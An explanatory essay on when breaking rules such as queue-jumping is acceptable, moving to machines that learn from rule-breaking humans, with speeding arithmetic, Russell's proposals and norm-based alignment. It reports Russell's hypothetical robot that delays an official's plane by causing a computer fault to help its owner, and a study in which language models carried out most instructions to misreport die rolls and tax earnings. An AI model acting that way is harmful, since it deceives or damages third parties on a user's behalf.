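A more sympathetic defense of rule-breakers is that nobody has a duty to do more than we can reasonably expect of people. Sie, a philosopher at Leiden University, cites Batson's work as evidence that people readily abandon moral principles when following them requires too much sacrifice. If almost everyone gives in once the sacrifice is large enough, it seems harsh to condemn them all. People may also stop using a moral code as a guide if nobody can live by it.

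The premise is plausible if "can't" means being unable to do something. We don't blame a woman for leaving her place in a queue because she has fainted. But choosing to break a rule doesn't prove that a person was unable to keep it, although keeping it does prove that she was able to. Someone who pushes in may have been able to wait for 20 minutes.

We can find out whether rule-breakers could have done otherwise by looking at what they do when their circumstances change. Danish taxpayers who received letters threatening an audit reported more of the income that only they could report, so at least some of them had already been able to report it. Batson's participants acted fairly once the experimenters made them self-aware, so they too had been capable of doing better.

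A defender can say that "expect" refers to what we can fairly ask of people, not what they are able to do. We don't think anyone has to wait her turn in a line if it means losing her job, even if she could bring herself to do it. That is right, but the defender now has to say how large a sacrifice is too large, which is a moral question. We can't answer it by observing that people give in at ten minutes, because many would do so even if they agreed that an hour was a fair thing to ask.

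Excusing someone is also different from agreeing with them. If a tired man cuts into a line after waiting four hours in another, the people behind him may forgive him without accepting that his time counts for more than theirs, or that the next tired person should do the same.

The ten-minute figure is more useful to the post office manager. If she knows that people start to push in when the wait is longer than ten minutes, she might hire a second clerk instead of relying on their consciences. Her conclusion is about how to run a queue, and it would be just as sensible if every queue-jumper were in the wrong.

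### A rule that everyone could accept

Contractualism is a family of views on which moral rules are the ones people would agree to live by together. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualism is attractive because it requires a rule-breaker to be able to justify her act to each person it burdens, and majority support or a greater benefit to others is not enough alone.

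Suppose the observer proposes his finding as a rule that anyone who would save more than ten minutes may go to the front. In a line of eleven, the last five people wait more than ten minutes, so they all move up. The person who was first now waits ten minutes, and the five who were behind him wait between 12 and 20. Those five may now go to the front. The line would never settle, and nobody has a reason to want such a rule.

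People could easily agree to other exceptions. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes queue stories in which one customer has already waited and paid for an apple, only to find that it is rotten. Letting such people go straight to the counter barely inconveniences everyone else, and anyone might need the same favour one day. The exception is acceptable because the customer has already waited, and how much time she saves hardly matters.

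One objection is that an imaginary agreement doesn't bind anybody because, as Ronald Dworkin pointed out, a contract we would have signed but didn't is no contract at all. Another objection is that the answer depends on who is agreeing. For example, Gil, who hardly uses the shared road, would reject a rule that each neighbour pays $10, but Fay would accept it.

Contractualists can answer the first objection by saying that the agreement is a way to check whether a rule is fair to each person who has to live under it, and isn't supposed to work like a promise. They can answer the second by asking what Gil could *reasonably* reject, given what the others would lose. This is a good answer, but it depends on a standard of fairness that nobody can find in Gil's or Fay's choices. People's choices can show how heavy a burden is for them, which is one thing a fair agreement has to take into account,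 but the premise determines how much that burden counts.

### Judging other people's exceptions

Researchers can ask people directly which exceptions they accept. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security, and read about several people who wanted to cut in. The 25 stories included a customer who had dropped his spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar, and someone who just wanted a sandwich. Participants said whether each person could go ahead, then estimated how much better or worse off various people would be and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in.

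People's acceptance of cutting in line varied by degrees from story to story. If they had applied a simple rule such as "no cutting", they would have rejected every case. A slightly better rule, such as "you may cut if you don't want the main thing the line is for", would have split the stories into two groups. Awad and colleagues found that acceptance was most closely related to participants' estimates of what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

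In an earlier version of the paper, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), estimates of how much others lost influenced whether participants accepted what the line-cutter did, but estimates of how much she gained seemed not to. This result matters even more for the observer because, if it is right, most people's standard for a good exception leaves out the rule-breaker's gain, which is what he measured in the post office.

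The result should be treated with some caution, because a diabetic who needs sugar surely gains more from cutting in line than someone who wants a sandwich, and it would be strange if that made no difference. Some participants said that line-cutters got little benefit even when people let them through, so participants may have understood the question in different ways.

Participants who read a story have to take the consequences on trust. *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used a video game instead. Eight characters line up to fetch water, and one leaves the line and heads straight for it. Forty-nine people watched this on 39 maps and rated how acceptable it was, from −50 to 50. Another 50 people estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all eight felt free to leave the line.

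Each of the 49 participants accepted some departures from the rule, so none treated it as absolute. On one map, a character sneaks into a narrow path to a well, which saves the group time overall and makes their finishing times more equal, while slowing the others only slightly. An economist who added up the minutes, as in Becker's formula, would have approved, but participants still thought he was wrong. A computer simulation suggested why. If all eight characters had headed straight for the well, they would have blocked the path and everyone would have been worse off.

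Kwon and colleagues predicted the average rating for each map from five measures. Four were about what actually happened, such as the total time saved and how many characters lost their place. The fifth was what would have happened if everyone had left the line. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings when they used all five measures, and 0.84 without the fifth. People therefore seem to consider what would happen if everyone left the line, but the actual consequences account for much of their judgement. The fifth measure helped to predict the ratings of 64 percent of individual participants.

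Nearly all the participants in that study had grown up in the United States. *How universal is universalization?* reports a similar video-game study with 2,652 people in 20 countries. The consequences of everyone breaking the rule were an important factor in people's judgements in every country, though they mattered more in some than in others.

### From accepting an exception to its being acceptable

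These judgements differ as evidence from the exceptions people make for themselves. A customer who pushes in saves the 20 minutes, whereas someone who judges a stranger in a story gains nothing either way. She also judges a type of case, while the customer who pushes in has said nothing about what others may do. If she says that a customer may replace a dropped spoon without waiting, she presumably means any customer, including one who delays her.

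The disadvantage of judgements is that people give up nothing by making them. Someone can disapprove of queue-jumping in a survey and jump a queue the same afternoon. Batson's students similarly took the better task and afterwards called a different choice more moral. So judgements are poor evidence of how people will behave when they have something to gain. They are better evidence of which exceptions people think anyone may take, and line 4 is a claim of that kind.

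The observer might therefore replace his first line with "Most people judge that a customer with a rotten apple may go to the front." He still needs a bridge premise to conclude that the customer may go to the front. Awad and colleagues are careful to describe their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right or wrong rather than what is right or wrong.

He needs the premise that people's judgements are a good guide to what is acceptable, at least when they understand the case and have nothing to gain. Many moral philosophers rely on something like it. Rawls, for instance, thought we should begin with our most careful judgements, look for principles that fit them, and revise either when the two conflict. It is hard to see how anyone could think about morality without first trusting some judgements.

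But disinterested majorities have been wrong before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also note that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty. These views can't both be right about the same case, unless what is right depends on local custom. Surveying each society would only show that they disagree. To settle the disagreement, people would have to give reasons, and some might have to change their minds.

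Inferring what people ought to weigh from their judgements still takes fewer steps than the other inferences. A judgement is already about what people may do, so the observer only has to show that the judges are reliable, without turning a fact about someone's wants into a standard for everyone.

With queues, he may sometimes need even less, only the premise that people may give away what is theirs. Awad and colleagues give the example of taking coffee grounds from a co-worker's desk, which may be fine if you know that she would agree. People waiting in a line can similarly give up their turns. If all ten would happily let the customer with the rotten apple go first, she wrongs none of them by going ahead, and a survey is decent evidence of whether they would. The customer who pushes in to save 20 minutes can't rely on that premise, because the people she passes haven't given her their turns.

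## Machines trained on rule-breaking choices

Engineers often train machines on records of what people have done. A company building a self-driving car might train its driving software on recordings of thousands of drivers, some of whom will have been speeding. Whether the car speeds too depends on what the software learns from them, which could be their actions, their goals or the rule some of them were breaking.

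### Actions, goals and rules

The simplest way to train a machine on people's choices is behavioural cloning, in which the machine learns to reproduce the actions seen in demonstrations. If 30 percent of the drivers on a road exceed the limit, a machine trained on recordings of them will speed 30 percent of the time. If the recordings include the time of day and the amount of traffic, it will speed in the conditions in which the drivers sped.

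Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that the driving would serve, and the machine then acts on that function. A simple version uses a logit model, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Let u be how much better speeding is for a driver than keeping to the limit, counting everything she cares about. The model puts the probability that she speeds at

1 / (1 + exp(−u))

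This equals 30 percent when u is −0.85. In the model, speeding is therefore slightly worse for the typical driver than keeping to the limit, and she sometimes speeds anyway because her choices are erratic.

Part of the −0.85 is her fear of fines. Suppose that fear contributes −1.5. If the machine faces no fines, its engineers remove that part. This raises u to +0.65, so the machine speeds about 66 percent of the time. Although the engineers have inferred the drivers' goals correctly, their car speeds more than twice as often as the drivers do.

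They also have to decide whether the machine should be as erratic as a person. If it always takes the better option, a small change in u can switch it from never speeding to always speeding.

| Method | Speeding with the fear of fines left in | Speeding with the fear of fines taken out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the drivers' actions | 30% | – |
| Infer their reward and choose as erratically as they do | 30% | 66% |
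| Infer their reward and always take the better option | 0% | 100% |

The recordings don't show that the fear of fines is worth −1.5. Drivers who speed 30 percent of the time could have a fear worth only −0.5, and removing it would then raise the machine's rate to 41 percent. Even if the fear is worth −1.5, the remaining +0.65 could combine a gain of 1.65 with a moral reluctance of −1. Engineers who removed the reluctance as well, because a machine feels no guilt, would get a car that speeds 84 percent of the time.

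The model also treats all drivers alike. Suppose instead that 30 percent always speed, another 20 percent would speed if there were no fines, and the other half never speed. Without fines, 50 percent would speed, not the model's 66 percent. To tell these cases apart, engineers would need to follow the same drivers over many trips and see what they do on roads without police. Even then, the engineers would have to assume that drivers are roughly trying to get what they want, since Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect minimiser fits any recording equally well.

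A machine could instead learn the rule. Imagine that its software can't read road signs and is comparing two explanations of the traffic. If there is a limit of 70 mph, 70 percent of drivers will do 70 or less. If there is no limit, only 40 percent will. The software records ten drivers, and seven of them do 70 or less. That result is about six times as likely if there is a limit:

(0.7 / 0.4)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.6)³ ≈ 6.3

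Ten more drivers with the same split would make it almost 40 times as likely. The software can therefore assign a high probability to a rule even when some of the people it observes break it, as long as it allows for violations. A program designed on the assumption that nobody breaks a real rule would rule out the limit after observing one speeder.

The rule the software infers may differ from the posted speed limit. If the police ignore anyone below 75, drivers may bunch at 74, and the software will put the limit at about 75. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the software the legal speed limit, but they have to rely on inference for unwritten rules, such as who goes first at a narrow bridge. In both cases, they still need to tell the software to follow the rule, because the recordings can't supply that instruction.

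### Understanding a bribe without taking one

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) proposed in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what those are, and should learn about them from what people do. He said a machine that learns from people who behave badly doesn't have to behave badly itself. If someone raids the fridge at night, for example, a robot could work out why she does it and perhaps help her resist.

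In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) describes an official who demands bribes for building permits because his salary won't pay for his children to go to university. A machine that observed him would learn how much he wants his children to be educated, and would look for ways to help that didn't make other people worse off. Observing him wouldn't lead it to take bribes itself, any more than studying crime leads a criminologist to commit it. Similarly, a robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there without becoming vegetarian itself, so it would still cook meat if its owners lent it to their meat-eating neighbours for a dinner party.

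This is a good answer to the original worry, which is really about cloning. It also shows the mistake in the car that speeds 66 percent of the time. Its engineers rewarded speeding, when most of its drivers presumably wanted to arrive sooner. A machine that had learned to help a driver arrive on time could remind her to leave home earlier, or tell the people she was meeting that she would be late. But engineers can't tell the two goals apart using recordings from one road, because a driver who is in a hurry and a driver who enjoys speed may both drive at 80. They would need to see, for example, which route each driver takes when the quicker one has a lower speed limit.

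The official's case is also easier than many others, because a machine might find his children a scholarship. Nobody would lose, so the machine wouldn't have to decide whose interests mattered more. Often there is no such solution, and the machine has to weigh one person's aims against other people's. If the driver has already left late, for example, she may be able to arrive on time only by putting others in more danger.

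### Whose aims count, and for how much

Russell knows that his proposal needs a way to do this. He rejects the simplest option, a machine that cares only about its owner. In one of his stories, a woman called Harriet has double-booked her wedding anniversary and a meeting with the secretary-general. Her robot solves the problem by causing a computer fault that delays the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for the damage wouldn't help much, because a loyal robot would take care not to get caught. Much of what it did, such as pushing into the checkout queue whenever it could, would also be legal but intolerable if millions of robots did it.

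He therefore wants machines to count everyone's preferences, and he leans towards Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism, which gives each person equal weight. In the car example, suppose that speeding does harm to other people worth −2 in the same units, and that the human drivers ignored this harm. If the car ignores it too, it speeds 66 percent of the time. If it gives the harm half weight, it speeds 41 percent of the time, and at full weight 21 percent. A car that always took the better option would stop speeding once the weight rose above 0.325. The recordings show at most what weight the drivers used, so the engineers have to get the right weight from somewhere else.

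The phrase "in the same units" raises a further problem. Russell discusses a doubt that the economist William Stanley Jevons raised in 1871 about comparing one person's feelings with another's. Alice might value a lollipop at +1 and a pinprick at −1, or at +1,000 and −1,000. Either way, she will give up at most one lollipop to avoid one pinprick, so her choices don't show how much either matters to her compared with how much it matters to someone else.

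The logit model hides this problem because it measures u relative to how erratic a person's choices are. If speeding is worth $10 more to a driver than keeping to the limit, she might speed 73 percent of the time. A driver twice as erratic, with the same $10 at stake, would speed 62 percent of the time. An engineer who assumed they were equally erratic would conclude that speeding mattered half as much to the second driver.

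Russell is less pessimistic than Jevons. He suspects that people's scales differ, but seldom by very large factors. A machine could start with a wide range of guesses and narrow it by observing people, perhaps with help from neuroscience. It could also use a common measure such as time, asking how many extra minutes in an airport lounge someone would accept to avoid a pinprick. This is a sensible working method, and people use something like it when they decide which of two children is more upset. But it assumes that a minute is worth about the same to everyone, which people's choices can't confirm, so giving everyone's minutes equal weight is a moral premise, though an attractive one.

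Adding up preferences can also reward people for being selfish. Russell models this with a caring factor, the weight a person gives to someone else's well-being compared with her own. If Alice's caring factor for Bob is zero, she will take anything from him that she can get away with. A machine that maximised the total would protect Bob from the worst of this. But if Bob cares about Alice, part of his happiness comes from hers, so the machine will typically leave him with less than she has. Among the neighbours with the shared road, those who cared most about the others would be asked to give most.

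Russell answers that Bob would be at peace with this result, and that if he resented it, a better model would include his resentment. But Harsanyi listed resentment among the preferences to ignore. A designer who follows both must decide whether Bob's complaint is a hostile feeling or a fair objection, which depends on what Bob was entitled to.

A company also could not sell a machine that treated everybody equally. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot says it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently than she does. Russell concludes that robots will need some extra loyalty to their owners, perhaps related to what the owners paid. A car buyer would probably expect the same loyalty, so the manufacturer would have to decide how much danger to strangers is acceptable to get her somewhere on time.

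### Learning how much people care

Researchers have tried to learn this kind of weight from behaviour. *Culturally-attuned AI*, a study from December 2025, used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how altruistic the members of a cultural group were from how they played an online game. It inferred a reward function instead of copying the players' choices because a machine with a reward function can also make choices in situations related but not identical to those it has seen.

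Suppose a player can give up two points so that another player gains five. If she does so out of sympathy, her caring factor is at least 0.4. A machine that had inferred this factor could apply it to sharing food or letting someone merge into traffic, while a clone would learn only to give away points in that game.

A machine could learn selfishness just as well by the same method. Fay's refusal to pay for the shared road implies a caring factor below about 0.26. A machine trained on her choices could apply that low weight in situations where she would never have behaved so badly. For example, she might still stop to help any one of the nine neighbours she let down if they needed to change a tyre.

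A caring factor also fails to separate sympathy from commitment. If Fay had paid for the road because it was her share, the method would record that she cared a lot about her neighbours, but not the rule she was following. A machine with this reward function would give them money when she owed them nothing, and might stop paying for the road if it found a cheaper way to help them.

*Culturally-attuned AI* presents the ability to fit in with the surrounding culture as an advantage. This ability would be useful for a robot that has to judge how much help people expect. It is less attractive where people are used to evading tax or jumping queues, unless the designer is willing to say that whatever a culture does is right for that culture.

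### Choosing a dishonest machine

In the examples so far, engineers chose the training data, but users can sometimes choose it too. *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), warned that people might hand dishonest work to machines by naming the result they wanted and ignoring how the machine got it. The three researchers and five colleagues later tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). They used the die-rolling task, this time paying participants one cent for each point they reported over ten rolls. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and someone who always claimed a six would make 60.

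Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others, split into three groups, had to instruct a machine to report them. One group told it which number to report for each possible roll. Another chose one of three sets of example reports to train it (honest, always six, or sometimes too high). The third turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, people in these three groups could choose to report the rolls themselves instead, and the figures below include only those who used the machine.

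| How participants reported | People in the first experiment | People in the second experiment | Honest in both experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each roll | 142 | 104 | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | 150 | 103 | About 50% |
| Set the dial | 153 | 99 | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues had expected more cheating with the training data and the dial, because people who used them never had to spell out a lie, but they had not expected the fall from 95 to 75 percent among people who did.

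The finding that only 15 percent were honest probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven positions and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so people who picked at random would have been honest about 14 percent of the time. Someone who left the dial near the middle may have thought she was asking for a reasonable compromise. The training-data result is harder to explain this way. One of the three datasets was honest, so random choice would have made 33 percent honest, and a separate group of people mostly predicted correctly what each dataset would make the machine do. The result is fairly good evidence that about half of the participants were willing to train a machine to cheat, whereas only about 5 percent cheated in person.

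The gain was the same in every group and nobody faced a fine, so the moral cost in the decision equation must have differed between groups. People were assigned to groups at random, so two engineers could study the same sort of people and reach different conclusions about their values. An engineer who inferred values from the datasets people picked would conclude that many of them cared little about honesty, while one who watched people report their own rolls would conclude that nearly all of them cared about it.

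People didn't seem to seek an excuse, though. In the second experiment, about half of the participants used the machine however they had to instruct it, so the easier methods of cheating didn't attract more people. When people could write instructions in ordinary language, they asked for about as much cheating from a machine as from a human assistant.

When told to cheat fully, many human assistants reported honestly, even though refusing lost them money. The language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 percent of such instructions, according to Köbis and colleagues, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 percent. In a further experiment, people reported earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Across both tasks, human assistants obeyed roughly 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, while the models obeyed about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the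 tax task.

Companies have since replaced all four models, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Simple reminders also reduced cheating. A flat ban on misreporting die rolls helped more than a general statement that dishonesty is unfair, and it worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. But a company would have to write such a ban for every kind of cheating, while a human assistant who dislikes lying wouldn't need a separate instruction for each.

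An honest machine may also be harder to sell. In another of their experiments, participants who saw assistants' past reports before picking one preferred dishonest assistants, whether human or machine. If customers choose cars the same way, a manufacturer whose software never speeds could lose business to one whose software does.

### Adding traffic rules to a driving system

Engineers who want a car to drive like a person but obey the law can add explicit traffic rules to what it has learned, for example by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Cutting the example car's speeding from 66 percent to 1 percent would take a penalty of about 5.2, three and a half times as large as the human drivers' fear of fines.

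Another way is to let the imitation software propose several paths and have a separate program discard the illegal ones. This would eliminate speeding, but sometimes no path is legal. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid white line, a car that may never cross the line will wait until the lorry is moved. Engineers can deal with this by ranking the rules, so that the car crosses the line if the road is clear but never drives at a pedestrian to avoid crossing it. The ranking is a moral judgement about which rules matter more, but people can read it and object to it more easily than they can to habits hidden in millions of recorded trips.

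Some automated driving breaks the law by design. Early in 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only on slow roads when it had detected nobody nearby, as many human drivers do. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said that failing to stop could increase the risk of a crash, and Tesla switched the feature off.

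In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the software had driven through red lights and into the wrong lanes. The same month, Tesla introduced a faster driving mode called Mad Max, and the agency asked the company for information about it. A person still has to supervise these cars and is legally responsible for their speed. When a car has nobody at the wheel, police have had no driver to ticket. A California law passed in 2024 lets officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead, starting in July 2026. Such laws give manufacturers some of the fear of punishment that the engineers in the example removed.

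There is a reasonable case for letting machines bend some rules. If the limit is 70 and almost everyone is doing 80, a self-driving car that stays at 70 forces many drivers to brake or change lanes. At a busy junction where nobody gives way, a car that never edges forward may never get across. Other drivers expect human behaviour and may react badly to anything else.

The case for matching the traffic is strongest where nearly everyone breaks the rule. In the example, 70 percent of drivers keep to the speed limit, so a car can match the traffic without speeding. Matching the traffic also doesn't help people who live near the road, who breathe more fumes when cars go faster.

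More importantly, a manufacturer that programs its cars to speed or use bus lanes adopts a policy for every car it has sold, whereas a driver who does these things makes an exception for herself. If a million cars all learned to use bus lanes, they would fill the lanes and lose the benefit. So when a manufacturer asks "What if everyone did that?", it is partly predicting what its own cars will cause.

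The cars would also change the traffic they were supposed to match. Suppose that 60 percent of the cars on a road are machines that speed 66 percent of the time, and the rest are driven by people who speed 30 percent of the time. Then 52 percent of the cars are speeding. In the first version of Crokidakis's model, once more than half of people break a rule, everyone else does better by breaking it too. Machines may not have this effect, because the evidence that Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan reviewed suggests that adults imitate machines less readily than they imitate people, although none of it concerned moral behaviour. But drivers overtaken by a car may not know whether a person is driving it.

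If a small amount of speeding is useful, regulators could allow it openly. They might let an automated car exceed the limit by up to 5 mph to keep pace with heavy traffic. People could argue about whether 5 mph was too much, and could change the figure if accidents rose. They would have trouble doing either if the car had learned to speed by copying drivers in a hurry.

### Norms instead of preferences

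A car that follows such a rule is applying a standard for how cars should behave, whatever its passenger would prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend this approach for AI systems in general in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They criticise "preferentism", a group of views on which people act roughly to satisfy their preferences and machines should also act to satisfy those preferences. They point out that most current methods assume something like this, including inverse reinforcement learning and the methods that train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.

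Some critics object that preferences are the wrong starting point for a machine, because people's preferences change with the situation and often result from their values and reasons. They also doubt that adding up preferences shows what is acceptable. They want each machine to meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and they want everyone with a stake in those standards to help set them.

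A good chauffeur, for example, gets his passenger to her meeting promptly, but he doesn't drive 80 in a 70 zone just because she would. He knows what she wants and what his job permits.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that engineers often confuse judgements about a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. The difference matters most for free riders. Fay would tell engineers that she would most like the others to pay for the road while she kept her money. But if they asked her what a good neighbour does, she would probably say that he pays his share. A machine that manages the road fund should use the second answer, which engineers could not infer from her conduct.

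Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the related complaint that revealed preferences don't separate values from everything else that affects behaviour. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Economists have tried to screen out choices that don't reflect what people value, such as those made under addiction. But Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to screen out requires a view about what is good for people, which preferences don't supply.

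Edelman and colleagues aren't satisfied with written rules either, because a list of instructions may not include the reason for each rule. They propose "thick" models of value, which record how values and norms support one another. If a machine's model records that a stop sign gives people time to see each other, the machine has some guidance at a junction where the traffic lights have failed. It could also identify a manoeuvre that is legal but defeats the purpose of the rule. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such models are still mostly theoretical and that few people have built one.

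Their argument extends to companies and governments, because a machine can do exactly what its operator intends and still harm everyone else. The carmaker whose customers prefer fast software has this problem. Better training data wouldn't solve it as long as the company that sold the fastest cars made the most money.

The main problem with norms is that they can be wrong. A machine that followed the norms of a slave society would have helped keep people enslaved. Edelman and colleagues cite the end of slavery to support their approach. They argue that a model that included people's reasons could show that people had improved, whereas a ranking of preferences would show only that they had changed their minds. But someone has to judge which reasons are good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest requiring that everyone affected agree to a standard. That would have ruled out slavery, but it would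 also give a say to people who disagree widely on questions such as how fast cars should go.

Norms also can't completely replace preferences. To set a reasonable speed limit, people need to know how much drivers value their time and how much residents mind the fumes. Speeding provides some evidence about how much drivers value their time.

Russell would accept some of this. He thinks that machines should aim at good consequences, but he agrees that they may often do better by following moral rules than by calculating everything afresh, as a chess program does when it uses standard openings. When a machine breaks a rule, he would also count the distress of people who believe strongly in that rule, but would not give it unlimited weight. On an ordinary trip, a self-driving car designed on his approach might drive the same way as one that followed agreed norms.

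The two cars would act differently when breaking a rule seemed likely to do more good than harm and nobody had agreed to an exception. Russell's car would break the rule if its estimates were good enough. The other would keep it, and would sometimes be late when it could safely have been on time. Russell's car would have learned how much a minute is worth largely from people who were breaking the rule. A small error in that estimate, repeated across a million cars, could do more harm than all the late arrivals, so for collective rules the delays are usually worth accepting.
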